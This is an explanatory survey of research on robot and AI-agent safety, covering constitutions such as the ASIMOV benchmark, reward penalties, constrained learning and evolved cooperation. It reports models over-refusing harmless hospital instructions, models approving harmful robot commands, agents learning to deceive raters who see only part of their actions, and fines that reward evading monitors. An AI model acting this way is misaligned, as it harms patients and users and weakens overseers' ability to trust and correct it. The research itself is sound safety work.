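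The ASIMOV benchmark was built to compare constitutions. Its questions describe a situation, sometimes with a picture, and ask whether an instruction is undesirable. Some questions come from the injury reports of American emergency departments. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that agree with human judgments. In "adversary" mode, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep obeying its constitution if it had one. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

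| Rules | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, the same constitution improved agreement by only 4.1 percentage points. Even that may overstate its benefit, because without a constitution the model was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a given rule. The three words "Do no harm" reached 86.3%, so the model evidently already had most of what it needed to answer these questions.

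The constitutions made much more difference in adversary mode, a reversal like the minus sign in Vanderelst and Winfield's program. Specific rules work better under such a reversal because they leave less to the model's sense of good and bad. For example, a robot can tell whether it has left a fenced area without deciding whether leaving would be wrong. But detail adds length. The best constitution has about 300,000 characters, roughly as many as a short novel, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for anyone to check. Another, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, averaged 82.3%.

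Adversary mode left the constitution in place, but a real attacker might delete it. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every command before the robot's body carried it out, on the same principle as the safety engineer's separate device. They didn't build one, but they tested a second check on seven driving scenes in which an attack had already produced a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. Without a constitution, the checking model caught five of the seven commands, or all seven when it was also told to reason step by step and treat the scene as real. With some constitutions, it caught all seven without those extra instructions. Seven scenes are too few to show how often such a check would fail.

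The rules also produced some strange decisions. In a live test, the model objected to cutting a banana because of a rule in its constitution to protect fragile items. One generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution needs a model with enough common sense to interpret it. The old difficulty with Asimov's laws therefore remains, because the robot still has to recognise and predict harm. A robot with a constitution relies on a neural network's judgment for this, whereas Winfield's robot used a table of scores that anyone could inspect.

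### Harmful instructions that models accepted

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that language models' judgment could be very poor. The models they tested accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to carry out sexual predation. Some models also labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". This is a particular problem for machine ethicists, whose robots are supposed to be safer because they represent people. A robot that represents some people as less trustworthy may apply even a good rule unfairly.

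When the study appeared in a journal in November 2025, Lindahl (2025) reported for Carnegie Mellon University that every tested model had approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and that robots powered by popular AI models were "currently unsafe" for general use. By then, the tested models were no longer current. They were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and an early Gemini, according to *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database.

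Newer models do better, but still not well enough. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and issued 270 harmful instructions. The models dated from January 2024 to April 2026 and included Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed for robots. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

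On average, the models broke the principles in response to 54.4% of the instructions. The best model did so for 6.3%, or 17 of the 270, and the worst for 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for models with private weights and 72.8% for those with public weights. Claude models averaged 13.5%, Gemini models 28.0% and GPT models 36.9%, although the GPT average includes the old GPT-3.5 Turbo at 93.3%. Newer models tended to be safer in both groups.

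Several of the instructions describe harm that physical limits don't prevent. In one, the robot has to stand in front of a nurse so that she can't reach a patient, and in another it has to ignore an emergency alarm. Instructions to delay an emergency response or adjust a medical device were harder for the models to refuse than openly destructive ones, perhaps because they sounded like ordinary work. Neutral wording also made the secret-tool offers in the card game harder to refuse.

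Nakao and Takemoto also added a general reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. Their violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model went from refusing 7% of harmless requests to refusing 96.3%, which made it useless as an attendant. A vague reminder is much weaker than a detailed constitution, but the result suggests that written rules are least effective for the most unsafe models.

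Refusing harmless instructions can also be dangerous in a hospital. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 34.4%. Across all 72 models, those that refused harmful instructions more often didn't generally refuse harmless ones more often, so a designer doesn't have to accept one fault to avoid the other. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the safer models did tend to refuse harmless instructions more often.

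### Judging a scene and acting in it

A model that correctly answers a question about a kitchen hazard may still be unsafe in a kitchen. With the question, the model already has a hint that something may be wrong and where to look. A working robot has to notice the hazard itself, decide what to do, carry out the movement and react if somebody gets in the way. If it notices 95% of hazards, judges 90% of those correctly and then moves safely 95% of the time, and these errors are independent, it handles only 81% of hazards safely, even though it would score 90% on a test of judgment alone.

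The ASIMOV benchmark tests judgment. Nakao and Takemoto came closer to testing action by having models produce a plan, but they assumed the robot would carry out each step correctly. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on following rules and giving yes-or-no answers don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow events over time.

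*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of ASIMOV, which adds videos of developing dangers and questions about the physical limits of a particular robot. According to a summary of the results in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, the leading models all violated those limits at least 30% of the time when they had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the image together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so newer ones may do better. *ARC* also reports that models understood danger better in text than in video, and that the smaller models that can run on board a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. A robot has to rely on these smaller models when it must react before a distant server can reply.

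Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics-ER on the injury questions with a safety constitution, but it doesn't rely on the model's judgment alone. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) states that models that control robots directly also need to work with lower-level safety controllers.

A robot may also judge correctly and do the wrong thing anyway, like the bidding agents that recognised their claims were false but made them while competing for a contract. Winfield's robot lost only a little time by rescuing a stand-in, and the models in the hospital simulation had nothing to gain by obeying a harmful order. None of these tests of built-in rules shows whether a robot would still follow its rules after training had rewarded it for breaking them.

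## The case for designing the reward

A written rule can conflict with what the robot's training rewards. Learning researchers would remove that conflict by changing the reward. Agents in the Gathering game fired at each other because a hit brought them more apples. If each hit had carried a penalty larger than that gain, the agents would have learned not to fire through the same learning process. This approach can also address harms that involve no speed or force, such as hoarding a charger, and the robot doesn't have to understand a rule. But the designer has to assign a number to each harm and have some way to detect it.

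### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a designer subtracts a fine F from a robot's reward whenever a monitor catches it taking the charger, which happens with probability p. Against a partner that shares, taking brings 4 − pF on average and sharing brings 2, so the fine deters only if

pF > 2.

If the monitor catches every grab, any fine above 2 is enough. The fine must exceed 4 if the monitor catches half of them, and 20 if it catches one in ten. If the partner also takes, the gain from taking is only 1, so half the fine would be enough.

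A fine on a learning robot is a number in its training, so a designer can set it at any size, but false alarms make a very large fine a bad idea. Suppose the monitor catches half of all grabs but also wrongly fines a sharing robot one time in ten. With a fine of F, sharing with a partner that also shares brings an average reward of 2 − 0.1F, which beats taking only if F is above 5. But if F is above 20, the reward for sharing is negative, and the robot does best to stay away from the charger until its battery dies. With a monitor that catches 90% of grabs and gives a false alarm one time in a hundred, any fine between about 2.3 and 200 would work. Improving the monitor therefore helps more than raising the fine, especially since a fine also gives the robot a reason to avoid detection.

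### Rewards that depend on how others fare

Instead of listing forbidden acts, a designer can make each agent's reward depend on what the others get. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

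Here rᵢ is what agent i earns in the game, and each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term lowers i's reward for each agent that earns more than i, and the β term lowers it for each agent that earns less. Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt.

At the charger, a robot that takes from a sharer ends up 4 units ahead, so guilt lowers its reward from 4 to 4 − 4β. Sharing with a sharer brings 2, so it is the better choice if β is above 0.5. Guilt doesn't help against a partner that takes, because sharing then leaves the robot with nothing and 4 units behind. Whether a robot should share therefore depends on how many of its partners do. With β at 0.75 and no envy, sharing is better only if more than half of them share. If envy (α) is set to 5 as well, sharing is better only if more than 95% do, because envy greatly lowers the robot's reward when it is exploited.

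Hughes and colleagues tested the formula in two games for five agents, where each apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apple growth depends on somebody cleaning the river, as in the version the language models played. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, any agent can fire a beam at another. The target loses 50 points and the agent that fires loses 1. Ordinary reward-seeking agents failed to cooperate in either game.

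The formula worked best with α at 5 and β at only 0.05, far below the 0.5 that the charger would require. The difference probably comes from timing. Agents pick apples at different moments, so each agent compares running totals that fade over time. The same apple therefore counts at every step until it has faded. If the totals fade by 3% per step, one apple counts about 33 times. For an agent whose companions have nothing, the guilt then adds up to about 1.7 points, more than the apple was worth.

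In Cleanup, guilt led two of the five agents to regularly clear large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high. Envy didn't help there, because fining an idle agent doesn't teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining others that overpicked. When the experimenters delayed the guilt and envy terms, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that these terms work as early warnings of damage that would otherwise show up much later.

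Building envy into a robot is risky. The fines in Harvest used up huge amounts of the group's reward. In another test, with two players, an agent could press a button that removed the apples its richer neighbour had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing, while a purely selfish agent did not. A designer who added envy to reduce aggression would be training the agent to harm a rival for no gain.

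### Choosing how much to share

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. It turns the division into an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. The designer gives each agent a target angle, and the agent learns from

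U = r − w |θ_target − θ|,

where r is its own reward and w sets the cost of each degree away from the target.

With w at 0.05 per degree, a robot with a 45° target gets 2 for sharing the charger with a sharer and 4 − 2.25, or 1.75, for taking from it. So it shares with a sharer, but it takes when its partner takes. A robot with a 90° target shares even with a taker, because getting 0 while its partner gets 4 matches its target exactly.

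McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the group's total reward and an equality score, which is 1 if every agent gets the same reward and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Targets | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
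|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Aiming for equal shares hardly helped. The angle takes no account of amounts, so agents can meet a 45° target with equal shares of almost nothing. Identical altruists earned much more in total, but most of it went to a few agents. Every agent's target was to let others have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, and a minority specialised in doing so. Giving agents different targets avoided this. In Cleanup it also more than tripled the total, though results there differed widely between populations.

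These populations provide little evidence of how generous agents would cope with selfish ones. The targets in a mixed population had a standard deviation of at most 11.3°, so a population averaging 75° would have contained almost no selfish agents. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable" and that Cleanup required a group made up of them.

### Generous agents among selfish ones

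Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured what happens when generous and selfish agents meet. In their game Trust-and-Split, two language models divide coins over several rounds. Each round, both get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The model with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they ask for too many in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over the whole game if they tell the truth and let the model with the winning hand take all the coins, since each wins about half the time.

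When Piche and colleagues rewarded each model for its own coins, the models learned to ask for everything and averaged 27.5 points per round. This happened in every model family they tested. When they rewarded each model for the sum of both players' points, the models averaged 49.9, nearly the maximum. But the shared reward worked only when both players had it. When these cooperators played the greedy models, they got 17.5 points and the greedy models got 50.6.

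Their remedy was Advantage Alignment, which leaves the points as they are and changes how the agent learns from them. An action's advantage is the amount by which it turned out better than usual, like the G − b in the basic learning rule. For agent 1, Advantage Alignment replaces its advantage A₁ with

A₁ + κ S A₂,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage from the same move, S is a sum of agent 1's own past advantages in which recent ones count most, and κ is a positive constant. If agent 1 has been doing well, S is positive, and moves that help its partner become more likely. If the partner has been exploiting it, S is negative, and moves that help the partner become less likely. The agent learns to return favours and to stop when its partner does.

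| Agent | Playing its own kind | Playing a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The reciprocating agent does almost as well against a greedy opponent as a greedy agent would. Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. Those trained against reciprocating agents learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned more reward. One trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

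These results are a good argument for training agents to reciprocate, but the method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. The successful runs all used models from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's advantages, which a company wouldn't normally have for a competitor's robot. A designer could also misuse such methods. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a study of agents that influence how others learn, warns that one agent could use the technique to manipulate another's learning for its own benefit.

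### A budget for harm

Constrained learning keeps harm separate from reward. The designer defines a cost, such as the number of collisions, and a budget c. The agent then maximises its reward R on condition that its average cost C stays within the budget. A common way to do this is to search for the policy that maximises

R − λ(C − c),

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price by

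λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − c)),

with η as a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

This way, the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. Suppose each shove gains a robot 2 units of reward, the robot shoves 0.5 times per episode unless the penalty exceeds that gain, and the budget is 0.1 shoves per episode. With η at 1, the penalty starts at zero and rises by 0.4 per round. After six rounds it is 2.4, and the robot stops shoving. The penalty then falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 2 and the robot shoves again. From then on, the robot shoves in about one round out of five, which averages 0.1 shoves per episode. So a robot that gains enough reward from harm will do as much of it as the budget allows.

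*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended constrained learning to groups and proposed two algorithms. In a group, each agent's actions can make it harder for the others to stay within their safety limits, as when a car runs a red light and causes a hazard for other drivers a moment later. MACPO updates the agents one after another, and each agent may make only small changes that it estimates will keep it within its limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses adjustable multipliers like the one above. It takes less computation, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it doesn't guarantee hard safety limits.

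In the experiments, both algorithms brought the cost down to almost zero. Algorithms without a budget kept violating the limits, though some earned more reward. *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, adds a third set of simulated tasks. The tests provide little evidence about rivalry, because all the agents shared the same reward. In many tasks, the agents controlled different parts of one simulated body, such as the legs of an ant, rather than separate robots.

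Another group's results were much less encouraging. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) compared the algorithms on a task where agents had to reach a goal while satisfying a shared constraint. These are its results with one obstacle.

| Algorithm | Reached the goal | Satisfied the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (MAPPO) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

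With MAPPO-Lagrangian, agents satisfied the constraint three times as often but reached the goal less than half as often, so they did both no more often than agents trained on reward alone. *SafeDiSTL* proposes a competing method, and researchers don't always tune their rivals' algorithms as carefully as their own. Even so, the near-zero costs that Gu and colleagues reported evidently don't carry over to every task.

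Even an algorithm that meets its budget perfectly may not be safe enough, because the budget is an average. Under a budget of 0.1 harms per episode, a delivery robot that makes 20 trips a day, each counted as an episode, could hurt two people a day. The average is also the same whether, in a hundred trips, one trip causes ten harms or ten trips cause one harm each.

If the budget is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because costs are never negative and C − c therefore can't drop below zero. One early accident can leave the multiplier so high that the agent avoids anything risky, including its task. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025), Zhang, So and colleagues report that existing algorithms train unstably when no violations are allowed. Their alternative solves the zero-violation problem directly. They tested it on eight tasks in two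 simulators and report more stable training than with penalties or multipliers.

### Penalising deception

A designer who wants to penalise deception first has to measure it, which is harder than counting collisions. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception by its effect on the listener. In one of their tasks, a language model acting as a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features. Another model estimates the buyer's beliefs about each feature before and after the conversation. The score, called belief misalignment, is the increase in the total distance between those beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of statements the seller made.

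Suppose the buyer starts out unsure about all five features, with a belief of 0.5 in each, so the total distance from the truth is 2.5. If the seller convinces the buyer that there is a garage when there isn't, the distance rises to 3. If the seller admits there is no garage, it falls to 2. If the seller never mentions the garage, it stays at 2.5. Unlike a count of false statements, this measure rates honesty above silence. That would matter for robots like those in Lausanne, which misled mostly by keeping their lamps dark. The measure also agreed better with human ratings of deception than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79.

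Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this score as a penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief misalignment fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a reduction of 77.6%. The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which might matter to a company that sells houses, though the researchers call it no significant sacrifice. A simpler method, training the model on filtered examples, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and left the task reward almost unchanged at 0.52. Asking a model to be truthful was less dependable. Two larger models with such instructions had misalignment scores of 0.33 and 0.75.

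They trained and tested the model on different conversations from the same housing task, so the result doesn't show whether it would also be honest about nutrition or charity, two of their other tasks. *When Agents Collude* (2026) offers some evidence that honesty can transfer. In its simulation of insider trading, models deceived more when they worked in groups than when they decided alone. General honesty training reduced the deception, even though it hadn't included the trading task. Having a stronger model learn from a weaker one reduced it more. However, neither method is a penalty on reward, and an automated judge decided what counted as deception.

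### Penalising collusion

Collusion is harder to penalise than a lie because each action can look innocent. Researchers have repeatedly found that pricing programs trained separately and unable to communicate learn to keep prices high. If an experimenter forces one program to cut its price, the other cuts too, and then both raise their prices again. Many economists interpret this response as punishment for undercutting. For example, if two sellers each earn 2 a day at the high price, one can earn 4 for a day by undercutting the other, but two days of a price war in which each earns 1 a day would cancel the gain.

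*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a training penalty called CURB to discourage this retaliation. It proves that a strong enough penalty prevents learning from settling on high prices that depend on the threat of punishment. It also reports that CURB greatly reduced collusion in two kinds of market and with two learning algorithms.

The proof doesn't cover high prices that persist for reasons other than retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether the price cuts that follow a deviation enforce the high price. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. When punishment didn't support the high prices, undercutting typically gained only hundredths of a percent,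 which may be too little for a learner to notice. A penalty on retaliation might not lower these prices.

A training penalty also can't help if agents don't train in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes pricing agents that are ready-made language models, working from written plans and a memory of past prices. These agents receive no reward while they set prices, so a regulator can't add a penalty to it. It would still be possible to audit the agents' behavior, as other researchers have proposed for pricing programs.

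### Whose interests the reward includes

Pricing agents that return each other's favours behave much like the reciprocating agents in Trust-and-Split, but customers pay for the cooperation. This illustrates a serious objection to reward design: the reward reflects people's interests only if somebody measures them. The "others" in the formulas for inequity aversion and social value orientation are the other players. Two robots with 45° targets would share a charger fairly and still leave it in front of a fire exit, because blocking the exit lowers neither robot's reward.

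Adding people to these formulas isn't straightforward. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other agent's recent reward, but a person has no such number for the agents to see. Even if she did, the formula divides each comparison by N − 1, so one person among 20 robots would make up a twentieth of the total. A designer could give her a larger weight, but a separate cost with its own budget is better because adding robots doesn't dilute it.

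Measuring only part of what matters to people can also make an agent worse. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) examined agents whose human raters see only part of what the agents do. Some agents deceived the raters before any further training. Training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks, because hidden actions that helped an agent succeed raised its reward and carried no penalty. The paper's own training method brought deception close to zero. In one task, agents trained with this method always confessed their errors and received low ratings for doing so.

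Researchers who study learning can reply that every safeguard depends on somebody noticing what can go wrong. A safety engineer has to decide which distances to limit, and a machine ethicist has to give the robot some way to recognise harm. A designer who discovers that robots are blocking a fire exit can penalise this in the reward and retrain them all. This reply is fair for harms that people quickly notice and can report, but weaker for successful deception, because the person who was misled may never complain.

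### Mistakes during learning

An agent that learns from penalties has to do something wrong before it receives one, so a robot penalized for hitting people has to hit someone before it can learn from the penalty. Rare harms make this worse. A robot that causes a certain injury once in 10,000 episodes will take 10,000 episodes, on average, to get its first example.

One answer is to start with a safe policy and change it slowly. Gu and colleagues proved that a version of their method improves the reward and stays within budget at every step. The proof limits how far the true cost can exceed the estimate after an update. The limit is the total change in all the agents' policies, on a scale called KL divergence, multiplied by

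ν = 4γM / (1 − γ)²,

where M is the largest amount by which any action can raise or lower the expected cost, and γ is the weight that the agent gives to each later step. If γ is 0.99 and M is 1, ν is 39,600. To keep the possible excess below 0.1, the policies could change by only 0.0000025 in total, which would make learning hopelessly slow.

The working algorithms therefore use approximations that allow larger steps. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations can produce a policy that breaks the budget, and they include a step that reduces the cost again. Their experiments also began with unsafe policies, which soon learned to obey the limits. That is a good result in a simulator, but in a hospital corridor people would get hurt while the robots were still learning.

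Most researchers let the robot make its mistakes in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody. That removes the danger of early training, but the robot can't learn there about harms that the simulator's designers left out. A robot that continues to learn after delivery will also keep trying new actions among real people.

A designer can combine the reward with a shield or filter that blocks dangerous actions while the robot learns. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) did this with drones. The learned policy handled conflicts over shared airspace, and a safety filter dealt with immediate danger. Three small real drones flew through two shared waypoints and on to their landing places in 12.95 seconds without conflict. A motion-tracking system supplied their positions, and they had no opponents. The filter makes early mistakes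 less dangerous, and the reward can discourage harms that the filter doesn't detect, if the designer can measure them.

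## The case for breeding cooperative robots

A designer can penalise robots for hiding food only after learning that they do it and finding a way to detect it. In the Lausanne experiments, breeding colonies of clones prevented the hiding without a reward for signalling or a rule about lamps. Evolutionary roboticists can therefore argue that whoever decides which robots reproduce can select for cooperation and against harm.

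People bred dogs to be docile long before anyone knew about genes. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. A robot breeder could likewise discard the genome of any robot that rams a person, without finding out which of its weights caused the collision.

This kind of culling makes a habit rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a test catches half of the aggressive robots in each generation, and mutation makes 2% of the offspring of peaceful robots aggressive. If all the robots that pass reproduce equally, the aggressive share settles at 4%, or higher if aggression also raises a robot's score. A breeder's task is much easier when helping others raises fitness, and evolutionary biology has a rule for when it does.

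### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a habit of helping spreads if

rb > c,

where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Suppose helping costs 1 unit and brings the recipient 4. Between unrelated robots, rb is 0, so selection removes the habit. At a relatedness of 0.25, rb is 1, which equals the cost, and the habit becomes more or less common only by chance. At 0.5, rb is 2 and helping spreads.

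The rule is easy to derive for robots that meet in pairs. Suppose a robot's partner is its clone with probability r and otherwise a random member of the population, in which a fraction p help. A helper's partner helps with probability r + (1 − r)p, so the helper gains b[r + (1 − r)p] − c on average. A robot that doesn't help receives help only from partners that aren't its clones, so it gains b(1 − r)p on average. The helper therefore gains rb − c more than the non-helper, however many robots already help.

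The charger case is more complicated because sharing costs a robot 2 units if its partner shares but only 1 if its partner takes. With the same mixture of clones and strangers, sharing starts to spread once r exceeds 1/2 but replaces taking completely only if r exceeds 2/3. When r is 0.6, the population settles with half of the robots sharing.

### Robots that could share credit

Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping in animals precisely enough to test Hamilton's rule. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested it on simulated robots, whose costs and benefits they could set. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot's network had 33 connections and three outputs, two for the wheels and one that determined whether the robot kept or shared the credit for a delivered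 item. A robot that kept the credit earned c points. If it shared the credit, it earned nothing, and the other seven robots split b points equally.

Each population had 200 groups, and a robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its own fitness. The experimenters controlled relatedness by varying the proportion of clones in the groups. For example, in a group with six copies of one genome and one copy each of two others, an average of 54% of a robot's companions are its clones. The experimenters combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

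The first robots had random networks and shared about half of their items. Sharing became the norm when r was greater than c/b, the condition set by the rule, and nearly disappeared when r was smaller. When the two were equal, the average stayed near half but the populations diverged, as expected when selection favours neither sharing nor selfishness. Mutation kept a few selfish robots in the generous populations and a few generous robots in the selfish ones.

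Among unrelated robots, sharing nearly vanished even when the robot that shared lost only a hundredth of what the others gained. This suggests that selecting the best individuals is unlikely to produce cooperation among unrelated robots.

Hamilton's rule also predicted where sharing would evolve even though the robots did not meet the assumptions behind its usual derivations, which are that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. In tests on two of the combinations, at least 40% of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot carried another. The rule's accuracy under these conditions is encouraging for engineers, because the weights of a neural network interact in complicated ways.

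However, the experiment made cooperation unusually simple. The designers gave the robots an output for sharing, and the value of a shared item never depended on what the other robots did, whereas payoffs at the charger do. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that such dependence is common in nature. The robots also could not attack one another, so the experiment shows that relatedness favours generosity but is weaker evidence about whether it prevents violence.

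Researchers still breed robots this way. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), each team has two e-pucks with the same genome, and its fitness is the average share of time the two spend over food, with no reward for signalling. The study used identical genomes and selection of whole teams because this combination is known to favour communication, which let the researchers vary how useful the signals were.

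### Aligning a robot's interest with the swarm's

If the members of a swarm aren't clones, a designer might try to score each robot on its contribution, meaning the difference between what the swarm achieves with it and without it. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, explain that this is hard because the difference depends on which other robots are present. An exact score requires a result for every subset of the swarm, and there are 1,024 subsets of ten robots and more than a million of twenty.

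A swarm of clones has one genome, so the designer can give that genome the swarm's score without calculating each robot's share of the credit. But the same controller has to be installed in every robot, which doesn't work for swarms that learn after deployment by passing parts of their controllers to their neighbours. In those swarms, the parts compete to spread from robot to robot. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even a slight mismatch between a robot's own measure of success and the swarm's task can make the swarm perform worse. Relatedness can partly compensate, since robots may evolve to take risks for others that carry the same parts.

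A designer can also build relatedness into a reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave learning agents artificial genomes and rewarded each one for its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes on which the two genomes match. They created 64 agents, one for every possible genome of six two-valued genes, and had each play Prisoner's Dilemmas against all the others. The agents learned to cooperate with partners when h was greater than c/b. When rewarded only for their own payoffs, they all learned to defect. Unlike r, h includes matches that occur by chance, so two random genomes match on about half of their genes.

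Partial similarity can divide a population into factions. Suppose agent A differs from B in two of the six genes and from C in two others. A has an h of 2/3 with each of them, but B and C have an h of only 1/3 with each other. If a helper loses half as much as the recipient gains, A cooperates with both while B and C defect against each other. Rosseau and colleagues welcome such relationships as a source of more complex social behaviour, but an engineer who wants peaceful robots would have reason to avoid them.

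Robots can follow Hamilton's rule without having genomes. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) replaces relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. A robot whose neighbour has a task four times as important will accept a loss of up to four times what the neighbour gains. In simulation, this let two robots swap places when they would otherwise have blocked each other. When their tasks differed in importance, the robot with the less important task backed up and took the longer detour. These robots aren't bred, so they can't evolve to be less altruistic, but somebody has to set the importance of every task.

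### Selecting whole groups

A breeder can also favor cooperation by selecting groups instead of individuals. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) describes a very simple version, which simulates 1,024 agents in groups of four. The program picks a successful group and then picks one of its members at random to be a parent, regardless of that agent's genes. Under this scheme, a robot that exploits its teammates is no more likely to reproduce than they are. According to *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), machine-learning researchers have built the same principle into other evolutionary algorithms.

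The breeder then needs a score to compare groups, and the obvious choice is a total across all members. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) scores groups of simulated agents partly on the resources their members take in, minus what they use up. It leaves out transfers between members, because one member's gain is another's loss.

Scoring robots by their combined total makes sense for measuring productivity, but a total can hide hoarding, as in the charger example. Selecting for the highest total would remove only the pairs in which both robots take. If the breeder instead scored each pair by its worse-off member, a pair that shares would score 2, a pair in which both take would score 1, and a pair in which only one takes would score 0.

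Groups also have to differ in how cooperative they are, so that the breeder can select the more cooperative ones. If half of a population are sharers and the breeder forms groups of ten at random, about 89% of the groups contain between three and seven sharers. In random groups of 100, about 96% contain between 40 and 60, so even the best groups are hardly more cooperative than the average. Groups of clones differ as much as possible, because each consists entirely of sharers or entirely of takers. The lack of variation among random groups may explain why selecting the best colonies of unrelated robots in Lausanne produced the worst foragers.

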